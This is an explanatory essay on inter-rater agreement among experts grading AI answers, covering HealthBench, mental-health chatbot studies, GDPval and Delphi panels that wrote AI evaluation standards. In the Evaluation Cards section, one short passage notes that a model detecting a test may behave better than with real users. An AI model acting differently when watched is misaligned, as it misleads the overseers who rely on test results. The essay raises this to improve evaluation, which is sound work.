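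Without a right answer, experimenters can't tell whether feedback has improved a value judgement. Dalkey thought they could at least test whether such a judgement had any substance. He proposed three signs: a reasonable distribution of answers instead of a flat or split one, convergence after feedback, and similar answers from similar groups. Experimenters who relied on the first sign would wrongly dismiss a real conflict of values, where organisers should expect a split. The second sign is also weak, because people converge on made-up feedback too.

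His third sign is the most useful for anyone writing a standard. Organisers with 40 panellists could randomly divide them into two panels of 20, run the same Delphi on each and compare the two checklists. Items that pass in only one panel depend on who happened to be in it or which comments circulated, and should not become requirements without further work. The comparison would take little more work than a single large Delphi, and it would show readers how much of the standard a similar group of experts would also have written. However, two panels that agree could still share a blind spot, and smaller panels give less precise results.

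## How far experts agree when they grade AI answers

Organisers who split a panel in two need to measure how well the halves match, and so does anyone comparing two physicians' grades of the same chatbot answers. The choice of measure matters because the same grades can look nearly unanimous on one measure and only a little better than chance on another.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

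Raw agreement is the share of items on which two experts give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead when nearly all the answers are safe. Two experts who call almost everything safe will then usually match, even if they never flag the same dangerous answer.

Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers as safe or dangerous. Both call 90 answers safe and 2 dangerous, and each flags 4 answers that the other calls safe. Raw agreement is 92%, but they agree on only 2 of the 10 answers that at least one of them flagged as dangerous.

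Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both physicians kept their totals but assigned their verdicts at random. Each physician called 94 answers safe and 6 dangerous, so pₑ = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 and κ = 0.29. On a widely used scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", though these labels are only conventions.

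The same gap between raw agreement and kappa appears in real data. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, two experts judged whether 100 dialogues were harmful. An AI model's verdicts matched theirs in 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. The paper calls this strong alignment, which fits the raw agreement much better than the kappas.

Kappa is unstable when one verdict is rare. If the two physicians had agreed on one more dangerous answer, with each still flagging six, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.47. Researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as kappa.

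For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, but the ICC can be low even when raters differ little, if the answers are similar in quality. If the raters contribute a variance of 0.5 and the answers differ in quality with a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.5. If the same raters grade answers whose quality has a variance of only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.17.

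The ICC has two main versions. If one rater always grades exactly one point higher than another, the consistency version counts this as perfect agreement, while the absolute-agreement version penalises the gap. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that AI judges could rank models consistently while disagreeing substantially about the scores. Absolute agreement is the relevant version for a standard with a pass mark, because a constant gap of one point can decide whether an answer passes.

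### Physicians grading HealthBench answers

OpenAI's HealthBench is the largest of these exercises. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria", which several physicians confirmed, apply to many. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts on these consensus criteria, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each case being one criterion applied to one answer. The disagreement rate was 22.5%, even though these criteria had the broadest support. Physicians who agree that a good answer asks for missing information can still disagree about whether a particular answer asked for enough. Disagreement was most common for seeking context (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), where a wrong verdict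 could be especially serious.

The physicians agreed 77.5% of the time, but they would agree about 65% of the time by chance because they marked 77.0% of criteria as met. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. This calculation is rough because it pools all the criteria and assumes every case had two graders, which is true of 94.1% of them.

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's own analysis, which put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. This range probably refers to macro F1, a score that gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one, which would explain why it seems to conflict with 77.5%. In the invented example, the F1 score is 0.96 for "safe" and 0.33 for "dangerous". Their average, the macro F1, is 0.65, far below the raw agreement of 92%. GPT-4.1, the AI model that grades HealthBench answers automatically, scored 0.709 against the physicians, about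 as well as they matched each other.

Differences in how harshly physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case or random. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so retraining or excluding unusual graders would barely help.

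We can infer little from these figures about the criteria that later researchers mostly rely on. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Only 15% of the 41,180 criteria were consensus criteria. Physicians might agree more about the others because they are more specific, or less because fewer colleagues checked them. It is also unclear how far physicians would agree about the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer test that *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, each with its own physician-written rubric.

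Agreement on whether a criterion is met also doesn't justify the points attached to it. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the people who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria gave no transparent reason for ranking one above another, and proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines and graded evidence instead. This would make the reasons easier to check, but it would still depend on expert judgement, since committees write the guidelines, and it is of little use where no guideline exists. Setting a minimum for credit is another choice. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, gives an answer no credit unless it meets enough of them, so a dispute over one criterion can reduce an answer's score to zero.

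### Clinicians grading mental-health answers

The three psychiatrists who split over disclaimers agreed poorly on all eight factors. Jafari and colleagues report intraclass correlations (ICCs) from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three sets of grades raises the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, but the ICC for boundaries reaches only 0.223.

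Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works with any number of raters. It was −0.203 for boundaries, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1. It is therefore doubtful that the negative value shows, as Jafari and colleagues concluded, that when one psychiatrist graded high, the others graded low. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, so the grades tended very weakly to rise together. The psychiatrists seem to have disagreed mainly about how strictly to grade, and less about which answers were better.

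In the paper's table, experts disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points on a five-point scale. Answers about suicidal ideation were close behind at 0.598, although the paper's summary says disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for answers about attention-deficit disorder. The difference between suicidal ideation and attention-deficit disorder is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point.

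The psychiatrists' agreement depended on which model's answers they were grading. On boundaries, they disagreed most about GPT-5, with an average deviation of 0.921, compared with 0.758 for Grok-4, the next highest. So a developer can't assume that graders who agreed about the last model will agree about the next one.

Other clinicians have agreed much better. For *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, practising clinicians rated the same simulated conversations and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The developers had narrowed the rubric's questions, arranged them as a flow and calibrated the clinicians beforehand. The psychiatrists in the other study had also practised together, so the narrower questions may explain much of the difference. But the *VERA-MH* conversations may also have varied more in quality, which alone would raise the figure. Narrowing the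 questions also has a drawback, since a rubric limited to what clinicians can easily agree on may leave out tone or judgement.

The accompanying validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), shows that a good overall figure can hide serious disagreement. When clinicians and an AI judge disagreed, the most common pattern was that the clinician chose "Best Practice" and the judge chose "High Potential for Harm". Four AI judges agreed with one another at 0.78, and each was even more consistent with itself across repeated runs, but neither result shows that the judges were right.

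The same two experts can also agree more on one quality than on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, kappa was 0.80 for how far answers soothed the user, 0.69 for how far they reframed the problem and 0.40 for how far they endorsed the user's position. The last estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with a much larger panel of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. The psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 answers to messages about serious mental-health situations. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from a new version of GPT-5 than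 from the older GPT-4o.

OpenAI doesn't report a kappa or the share of answers that the clinicians found desirable, and how to interpret the 71% to 77% agreement depends heavily on that share. If half the answers were desirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If 80% were, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than any single verdict, because random disagreement tends to cancel out over hundreds of answers. But different clinicians could find a much higher or lower absolute rate of undesired answers. This matters because OpenAI uses evaluations built with these clinicians before it releases new models.

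In a later post about recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI discussed risks that become clear only over time, through signals spread across several messages. Clinicians who grade a single answer can't see these signals, so some of their disagreement may come from guessing at the rest of the conversation.

High agreement doesn't require clinical expertise either. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging answers to people with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialists then applied the criteria and reached substantial agreement. This suggests the criteria were clear, but the non-specialists could all have missed something a psychiatrist would notice.

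### Professionals comparing finished work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals for preferences instead of grades. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs. For 220 of its tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by models and by a human professional, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. Human graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

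These percentages include partial credit, unlike raw agreement. The researchers scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so they got half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Graders choosing at random among the three verdicts would score about 56%, or 50% if they never called a tie. Compared with those baselines, 70.8% is modest for people with years of experience in the occupation.

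Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for weaker models, which they attribute to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. Chance may also contribute. If graders prefer the human's work 85% of the time, the model's 10% of the time and call a tie 5% of the time, random verdicts in those proportions would produce 78% agreement. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered ratings, although Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and similar measures are less directly applicable to scores with three ordered levels.

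Some of the disagreement probably reflects different priorities. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert who cares most about polished presentation could reasonably prefer a different model from one who checks every calculation. The overall win rate combines these preferences, so it depends on how common each was among the recruited graders.

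*MKA* (2026), a later test of AI agents on professional tasks, applied GDPval's measure of agreement to pass or fail verdicts on separate criteria. Human experts agreed 99.8% of the time. Unlike GDPval, *MKA* also reports the agreement expected by chance, 57.6%, and a chance-corrected figure of 0.996. Such high agreement suggests that the graders had almost nothing left to decide, and that most of the judgement went into writing the criteria.

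Experts who write their own criteria produce quite different lists. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), independently written rubrics for the same business tasks had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics typically differed by 3.6 criteria. Only 46.7% of pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other. Graders on a test can therefore agree very closely just because they share one expert's rubric, which has already settled the disputed questions.

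### Disputed answer keys

An answer key that gives each question one correct answer doesn't always avoid these problems. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions written by specialists, is an example. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the exam's defects into errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution. A question may be ambiguous, lack a necessary condition or depend on a theory that later work has overturned. An answer may be wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify. A solution may apply a valid rule in a field where it doesn't hold, or two methods may lead to different conclusions.

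Most of these disputes are about facts or wording, so reviewers can often settle them by checking a proof or rewriting the question. They shouldn't settle them by vote, because if one specialist finds a mistake in the proof, the answer key is wrong even if five others accept the answer. But when an ambiguous question has two defensible answers, correcting the key means choosing one reading, and a model that chose the other will lose the point. It is usually better to rewrite or remove the question.

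Even a sound answer key can go out of date as a field advances. A test's maintainers therefore need a procedure for appeals, and they should recalculate old scores whenever they change an answer.

### How several verdicts become one

When experts disagree, most test makers still record a single label. The simplest method is a majority vote, which discards the minority's verdict and the size of the split, so a 2–1 vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

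A majority label can also depend a lot on who votes. Suppose 60% of all qualified physicians would accept a certain answer. A randomly chosen panel of three would still reject it about 35% of the time, and a panel of 15 would reject it about 20% of the time. In HealthBench, nearly every case has two graders, so when they disagree there is no majority.

When two experts disagree, adjudication gives the decision to a third, usually a senior one. This makes sense if the first two missed a fact or misread the rubric. If they hold different values, the adjudicator's preference becomes the standard, and the reasons for the rejected grade are lost unless the organisers record them. Naming the adjudicator and publishing how often he or she overruled each grader would at least let readers see whose view the standard reflects.

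Test makers can instead keep only the cases or criteria that every reviewer accepts. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a test built from clinical dilemmas, researchers sent 110 cases to physicians and kept the 50 that two physicians approved. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on medical-record tasks, used a panel of 11 physicians and several rounds of review, and kept only tasks with full approval.

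The cases this filter discards depend on the question the reviewers answer. The physicians in the dilemma study approved the realism of the case and the choices offered, so a case could survive even if they disagreed about which to choose. But if reviewers have to agree on the correct response, the filter removes the cases on which good doctors differ. The remaining cases have agreed answers, but a test built from them may make models look safer than they would be in ordinary practice.

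Some researchers defend a merged label by showing that it agrees closely with each expert. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), two clinicians reviewing medical-record questions agreed with each other on 80% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.69. A reference verdict produced with AI models agreed with them more closely, at 0.87 and 0.81. *What Users Cannot See* explains that a similar result isn't evidence that a model judges better than the experts, because averaging two ratings removes some of each person's quirks, so agreement with the average can exceed agreement between the people. The clinicians in *CliniCARE-Bench* had also read three AI-written reports before giving their verdicts, which may have pulled both of them toward the reference.

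### Forum AI's account of its own method

The most elaborate way of merging judgements uses interviews to find out why experts decide as they do. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, describes its version in a white paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports several hundred hours of interviews with senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. The interviewers show experts AI answers and ask which details influenced their judgement and what would have changed it. A small internal group then turns the transcripts into written standards and revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently.

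Other experts use the finished standards to label a set of answers. If two of them disagree, a senior expert decides. If the disagreement seems to be what the company calls "reasonable pluralism", meaning that sensible experts differ at a deep level, the company asks a larger group. If that group can't agree, the majority decides. The company then builds an AI judge that reproduces the resulting labels.

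Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on AI answers about the news and set a minimum agreement of 0.67, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Two experts who had not helped to write the standards reached 0.83 when they sorted cited sources by type, 0.72 when they judged whether answers were politically neutral, and only 0.65 when they judged which way an answer leaned. For whether a source was state-controlled, alpha was 0.93 in the first set of answers and 0.69 in the second, partly because such sources were rare in the second set. The results are imprecise because each task had only two raters. The 95% interval for neutrality runs from 0.60 to 0.83, which includes values below the minimum.

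The white paper also compares the company's expert-guided AI judge with AI agents that wrote their own rubrics. The company's judge was far better at identifying bad sources (kappa of 0.79, against 0.30 and 0.03). But the other agents received only a minimal task description and no expert labels, while the researchers defined "bad" using the experts' own categories. The comparison shows that an AI agent can't easily guess a standard it hasn't seen, not that the experts' standard is better. Even the company's judge correlated weakly (0.37) with the experts' scores for the overall sourcing of each answer.

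Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI developers can't credibly grade their own products. The same reasoning applies to a company testing its own evaluation method, especially since this one doesn't publish its test sets. The interviews are still promising because they can reveal when two experts gave the same grade for different reasons. But the internal group keeps the patterns of reasoning that recur across experts, so a reason that only one expert gave may never reach the written standard, even if it was the best one. The company concedes in its white paper that using one label per answer removes ambiguity that may be meaningful, and that another panel of equally qualified experts might produce different labels. It plans to mark ambiguous cases in future work.

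### Whether to merge the ratings at all

Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the ratings separate, because averaging can produce a grade that matches neither psychiatrist's view. They suggest asking experts to declare their clinical approach before grading, then reporting the ratings by approach. Developers could merge the grades for qualities on which experts agree reasonably well and send the most disputed answers for human review. Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the full distribution of ratings because it distinguishes a model that made a mistake from one that sided with a minority of physicians.

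This argument holds only if the spread contains information. It evidently does for boundaries, since the psychiatrists' split was so regular. This is less clear for HealthBench, because no physician graded the same case twice, so researchers can't tell stable differences of opinion from passing ones. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis of one borderline condition only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similarly inconsistent, part of the spread is noise, and averaging is the right way to handle it. Organisers could test for this by asking graders to regrade a sample of cases a few weeks later.

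Reporting results by clinical approach also needs more evidence. With only one psychiatrist for each of the three approaches, differences between the approaches can't be separated from differences between the individuals. A larger study could recruit several psychiatrists who declare the same approach and check whether they agree with each other more than with the rest.

A developer either releases a model or doesn't, and that decision needs one rule, but the rule can use all the ratings. Suppose three clinicians each grade the same 1,000 answers and flag any they consider dangerous. Of these answers, 940 get no flags, 40 get one, 15 get two and 5 get three. The developer will release the model only if at most 2.5% of its answers are dangerous.

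| What counts as dangerous | Rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician flags the answer | 6.0% | Withhold |
| Average share of dangerous verdicts | 2.8% | Withhold |
| A majority flags the answer | 2.0% | Release |
| All three clinicians flag the answer | 0.5% | Release |

All four rules give a definite decision, but they give different weight to a clinician who is outvoted. A developer who stores only majority labels has already chosen the third rule, perhaps without noticing. Keeping the individual ratings lets the developer choose a rule deliberately and lets an outside reviewer check whether another reasonable rule would have reversed the decision.

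For severe harms, one clinician's warning should probably be enough to trigger a closer look, since missing a dangerous answer is worse than reviewing a safe one. But it would be a poor reason to block a model's release automatically. The share of answers flagged by at least one clinician can only grow as more clinicians are added, and with enough of them almost any model would fail. A release rule based on that share therefore has to fix the number of graders as well as the maximum share allowed.

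Keeping each expert's rating is expensive because several experts must grade each answer, and one comparison can take an hour, as in GDPval. A developer who wants to release a model could also look at the ratings first and then choose a rule for combining them that permits the release. Choosing the rule before grading begins prevents this, as it does with a Delphi panel's consensus rule.

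## Delphi panels that wrote evaluation standards for AI

A developer that fixes its release rule in advance still has to decide how to test the model and what to publish about the test. Evals-consensus, the Delphi project mentioned earlier, set out to write a common list of evaluation practices. Its organisers preregistered the protocol, committing to a plan before they collected any ratings, and announced their results in 2026.

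### What the Evals-consensus panel accepted

According to the announcement, 121 people took part over two rounds. They came from four groups: academia and civil society, AI companies, auditors and other third-party evaluators, and government institutes and regulators. They accepted 27 of 32 practices (84%) and 73 of 109 sub-items (67%), which are more specific requirements within the practices.

A lower rate for sub-items is consistent with people agreeing more easily about principles than about details. Hardly anyone would oppose a practice such as "testers document how they scored the answers", but people might object to a sub-item that required testers to publish every grader's verdict, for example because of the cost or the graders' privacy. Some details are also useful for one kind of test and pointless for another. The accepted sub-items are probably the more valuable part of the result,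 because they specify what a tester should do.

The accepted practices and sub-items add up to 100 entries. Delphi panellists normally rate each item separately, so they don't have to say which items they would drop to make room for others. At half an hour per entry, a tester would need 50 hours to work through the list. A government institute could easily spare that time, but a small research group might not be able to. Organisers could ask panellists which ten entries they would keep if testers had time for only ten.

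The announcement's total of 121 does not show how many people answered both rounds, so readers cannot tell whether dropout affected the result.

Recruitment was at least partly open. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* told its readers that they could use the project's website to propose themselves as participants. An open call brings in people the organisers have never heard of, but it also favours people interested enough in evaluation to read a newsletter about it. They are probably keener on careful documentation than the average engineer who has to produce it.

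### Two rules for four groups

The project used two consensus rules. The first required support from at least half of every group, and the second required more than 70% support in at least two groups. In the earlier example of twenty experts, publishing every prompt would fail the first rule because only one of the five developers supported it, but it would pass the second.

The second rule excludes practices with broad but moderate support. A practice supported by 60% of each group would pass the first rule but fail the second, because no group's support is above 70%. Together, the rules require strong support in at least one group and no majority opposition in any group.

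That combination suits a voluntary standard, because AI companies would probably ignore a list that most of their employees on the panel had rejected. But it also lets those employees veto disclosures that auditors and regulators consider essential. A regulator should therefore read the list as what all four groups would accept, which may be less than good testing requires.

The effect of the rules also depends on how the groups were drawn, because requiring half of every group to agree protects only the interests that the organisers chose to count separately. Academia and civil society shared one group, so professors could outvote advocacy organisations, and the dissent would not affect the verdict. People who only use AI systems had no group of their own.

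Small groups make the first rule somewhat erratic. If the 121 participants had divided evenly among the four groups, each would have had about 30 members, well above the 15 to 20 that methodologists recommend for separate analysis. But even if 60% of the people eligible for each group supported a practice, fewer than half the members of a random group of 30 would support it about 10% of the time. This would happen in at least one of the four groups about a third of the time, and the practice would fail. The real uncertainty is larger because volunteers are not a random sample, and a practice that narrowly failed in one group might well have passed with a slightly different panel.

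### From 730 recommendations to 32 practices

The candidate items came from a systematic review of earlier advice on AI evaluation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe this review in *Evaluation Cards* as part of their project, a system for presenting evaluation results. They preregistered the review and found 748 candidate papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 52 met their criteria. Papers had to propose practices, frameworks or reporting standards for evaluating AI systems.

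Two reviewers then independently extracted and coded 730 recommendations, an average of 14 per paper. They recorded when, where, how and why each one applied, and classified it by features such as type and intent. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.865 and 0.895 for features with a single label and a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.916 and 0.964 for features that could have several. They agreed far more than the psychiatrists who graded chatbots, but their task was also much easier, because they only had to identify what a paper recommended, such as a pilot study, and didn't have to judge whether it was worthwhile.

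The researchers organised the recommendations using "best fit" framework synthesis. In this method, reviewers start with categories from existing frameworks, place each recommendation where it fits, and add or change categories for any that don't fit. Reuel and colleagues also drew on feedback from experts. They ended up with five categories that correspond to stages in the life of an evaluation.

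| Stage | What the recommendations cover |
|---|---|
| Design | Goals and what the test is supposed to measure, validity, choice of tasks, ethics, preregistration of the design |
| Before execution | Protocol, scoring, held-out questions, pilots and baselines, contamination, gaming and models' awareness of being tested |
| Execution | Logs and settings needed to repeat the run, changes made along the way, analysis |
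| Lifecycle | Access to the data, later use and maintenance of the test |
| Reporting and publication | Transparency, how the work was done, replication |

Testers keep held-out questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Contamination means that the questions have reached a model anyway, usually through its training data. Some recommendations deal with test awareness because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users.

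A list drawn from 52 papers has a much broader base than one drafted from memory by a steering committee. The papers are not fully independent, though, since researchers in a small field read and cite one another. The method can also miss unpublished practices, including whatever companies have learned from testing their own models in private.

The 730 recommendations also had to be condensed into 141 practices and sub-items, so each final entry stands for about five recommendations on average. At this step, wording becomes vaguer or stricter than anything in the original papers. A panel votes on the merged version, so readers need a record linking each ballot item to its source papers to understand what the panel voted on.

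The teams behind the review and the Delphi overlapped. *Evaluation Cards* lists Andrea Loehr, with the affiliation Evals Consensus, and David Manheim among its authors. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces Manheim as head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, apparently the same project. The overlap is not improper, and people who have read the literature are the obvious ones to draft the items. But if the Evals-consensus list and the Evaluation Cards categories turn out to be similar, that would not independently confirm either, because both grew out of the same review.

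### The practices that failed

Five practices did not reach consensus. The panel split over pilots and over readiness checks that outsiders can verify.

A pilot is a small trial run before the main test. Testers might try 20 of their 500 questions first and discover that the automatic grader marks "0.5" as wrong because the answer key says "1/2". Finding this early saves a lot of money if experts are going to spend an hour on each answer. If the whole test is automatic and takes ten minutes, testers can run it, notice the fault and run it again. People with different tests in mind could therefore disagree about pilots even if they agree on everything else. The organisers could resolve this by asking about expensive and cheap tests in separate items, as RAND/UCLA panels do for different kinds of patients.

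A readiness check establishes whether everything is in place before the main run starts. To make it verifiable, testers might deposit a dated copy of the protocol and grading code with an outside body. A regulator could then confirm that the testers had not changed the pass mark after seeing the results. A company could object that this delays a release, or that the code reveals which dangerous abilities it tests for. Better wording might resolve the objection about the code, for instance by letting the outside body keep the files confidential. The objection about delay is harder to resolve, because how much delay a company should accept for the sake of outside trust is partly a question of values.

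Because the rule requires support from half of every group, a practice that everyone else favours still fails if one group's support is 49%. The result therefore doesn't show that the panel considered either practice a bad idea. The five failures are best read as unsettled, and a tester working on something expensive or dangerous has good reason to run a pilot anyway.

Reuel and colleagues treat pilots differently because their system collects information from existing public sources, which rarely mention pilots. They therefore leave pilot runs, commitments made before the main run, and changes made during it to other records, such as preregistrations. A reader of an evaluation card usually can't tell whether the testers ran a pilot.

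### How far current reporting is from the standard

Agreed practices help little if testers ignore them. Reuel and colleagues note that developers and researchers have rarely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, and attribute this to the effort it takes and its overlap with model cards. They therefore built software to collect the information automatically. It merges benchmark descriptions, records of test runs and model data, then flags what is missing.

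Part of this work is establishing what a score refers to. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous because MATH is a family of tests. The score comes from the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The system records each score under five headings: the family of tests, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. A Delphi panel can agree unanimously that testers should "name the test they used" without settling any of these details.

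To find out what readers need, the team interviewed 12 people from nine organisations (the paper's abstract says ten) between February and April 2026. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could repeat a test. It was mainly policy staff who asked whether the documentation was complete enough to support a decision, and all of them wanted to know who had reported the result. The sample is small, but the difference makes it plausible that groups on a Delphi panel value different items, which is the main reason to count their votes separately.

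The software then checked 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. Reuel and colleagues grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on answer length was missing in 95.6% of cases, and temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing in 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the plan for the evaluation and its limits were missing every time.

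For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an independent party had published results. The independent parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers reported none. Companies would therefore have to change their habits the most, which strengthens the case for requiring their support but also makes their veto more worrying.

Another of the paper's headline figures is less convincing. Median completeness of documentation across 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, measured against 28 fields. But the software found a matching description for only 211 of the benchmarks. For the other 424, the fields that such a description would fill are empty even if the benchmark's creators published the information. These are two-thirds of the total, so the median probably falls among them. One field, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, relies on voluntary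 submissions and was empty for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record and expect any platform using the same sources to find them. They may be right, but a platform with better sources could find fewer gaps.

The figures on disagreement between testers show why missing settings matter. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, two or more organisations had published scores on the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. Different settings can cause such gaps, but a reader who doesn't know the settings cannot tell whether they did. However, the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a test with 100 questions a handful of answers can produce a gap of that size.

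### Older panels in medicine

Medical researchers have been using Delphi panels to write AI standards for longer. One of the best-known results is Metrics Reloaded, a framework published in 2024 for choosing how to score algorithms that analyse medical images. A large international consortium developed it through a multi-stage Delphi process. It predates most work on testing general-purpose chatbots and concerns narrower tasks, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease or outlining a tumour.

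The problem it addresses is easy to show with numbers. Suppose a scan contains a tumour of 10,000 pixels and another of 100 pixels. An algorithm outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one. The Dice score, a common measure of overlap, is twice the number of pixels that the algorithm's outline shares with the correct one, divided by the total number of pixels in both:

2 × 10,000/(10,000 + 10,100) = 0.995

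This score is almost perfect, although the algorithm found only one of two tumours. If the doctor needs to know how many tumours there are, the right measure is the share of tumours found, which is 50%.

Metrics Reloaded has users describe their problem before choosing a measure. This description, which the consortium calls a "problem fingerprint", covers what the doctor cares about, the size and shape of the structures, the data and the algorithm's output. The framework then leads users to suitable measures and points out their pitfalls.

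Arithmetic proves that the Dice score can hide a missed tumour, but experts are needed to say which mistakes matter to patients and which fingerprints occur in practice. A panel that writes standards for chatbots could likewise prove what it can and vote only on the rest. The consortium's members also helped to build the framework they agreed on, so their agreement is weaker evidence than approval from experts who had no part in writing it.

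The panel on validating surgical AI shows how hard it is to keep experts involved in a long process. It ran for six rounds, twice the three that Rowe and Wright consider generally enough. Between 46% and 70% of the panel took part in each round, and final agreement was above 90%.

The final figure covers only the people who voted. Depending on how many voted in the last round, 90% agreement would amount to between 41% and 63% of the whole panel.

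Participation rates also show little about whether the same people took part in each round. If 46% of a panel took part in one round and 70% in another, as few as 16% may have taken part in both. The overlap was probably much larger, because some people answer every questionnaire and others answer hardly any.

A small Delphi panel can keep all its members to the end. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026) reports a Delphi study on robots that use AI to help remove blood clots from arteries in the brain. Engineers test such robots in models of blood vessels before using them on patients, and the panel considered which models and measures of success they should use. The panel's members came from five countries on two continents. The paper reports a yield of 100% at every step, which presumably means that nobody dropped out.

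The paper takes full participation, together with the mix of members, as a sign that the results are a reasonable estimate of best practice. Full participation means that no dissenters left, but it doesn't show who was missing from the start. The paper concedes that the panel was small and unlikely to represent everyone with a stake, since many experts may not have heard of the initiative or had time to join, and that members may have understood the questions differently. It is hard to say whether this panel's result or the surgical panel's deserves more trust, because this panel kept all of a narrow group while the surgical one was missing a large part of its panel in every round.

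### Turning ratings into weights

Another group of health researchers wanted a single score for comparing health chatbots, so they had to decide how much each accepted criterion should count. They converted their Delphi ratings into weights with the analytic hierarchy process, a method the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s.

Judges compare criteria in pairs, saying how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (overwhelmingly more important). If judges consider safety twice as important as accuracy, accuracy three times as important as clarity, and safety six times as important as clarity, their answers are fully consistent, since 2 × 3 = 6. The weights are then in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, which gives safety 60%, accuracy 30% and clarity 10%.

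Real answers are rarely so consistent. Judges might say that safety is only four times as important as clarity. The analyst then puts the comparisons in a table and takes the geometric mean of each row. The safety row contains 1, 2 and 4, whose geometric mean is 2. The accuracy row contains ½, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1.14, and the clarity row contains ¼, ⅓ and 1, with a mean of 0.44. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three gives weights of 56%, 32% and 12%. With more than three criteria, analysts often use a slightly different calculation, the principal eigenvector of the table.

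A consistency ratio then shows how badly the comparisons conflict:

CR = (λ − n)/((n − 1) × RI)

Here n is the number of criteria, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table, and RI is the average value of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for tables filled in at random. If the answers are perfectly consistent, λ equals n. For three criteria, RI is about 0.58. In the example, λ is 3.018, so the ratio is about 0.016. Analysts usually accept a ratio below 0.1.

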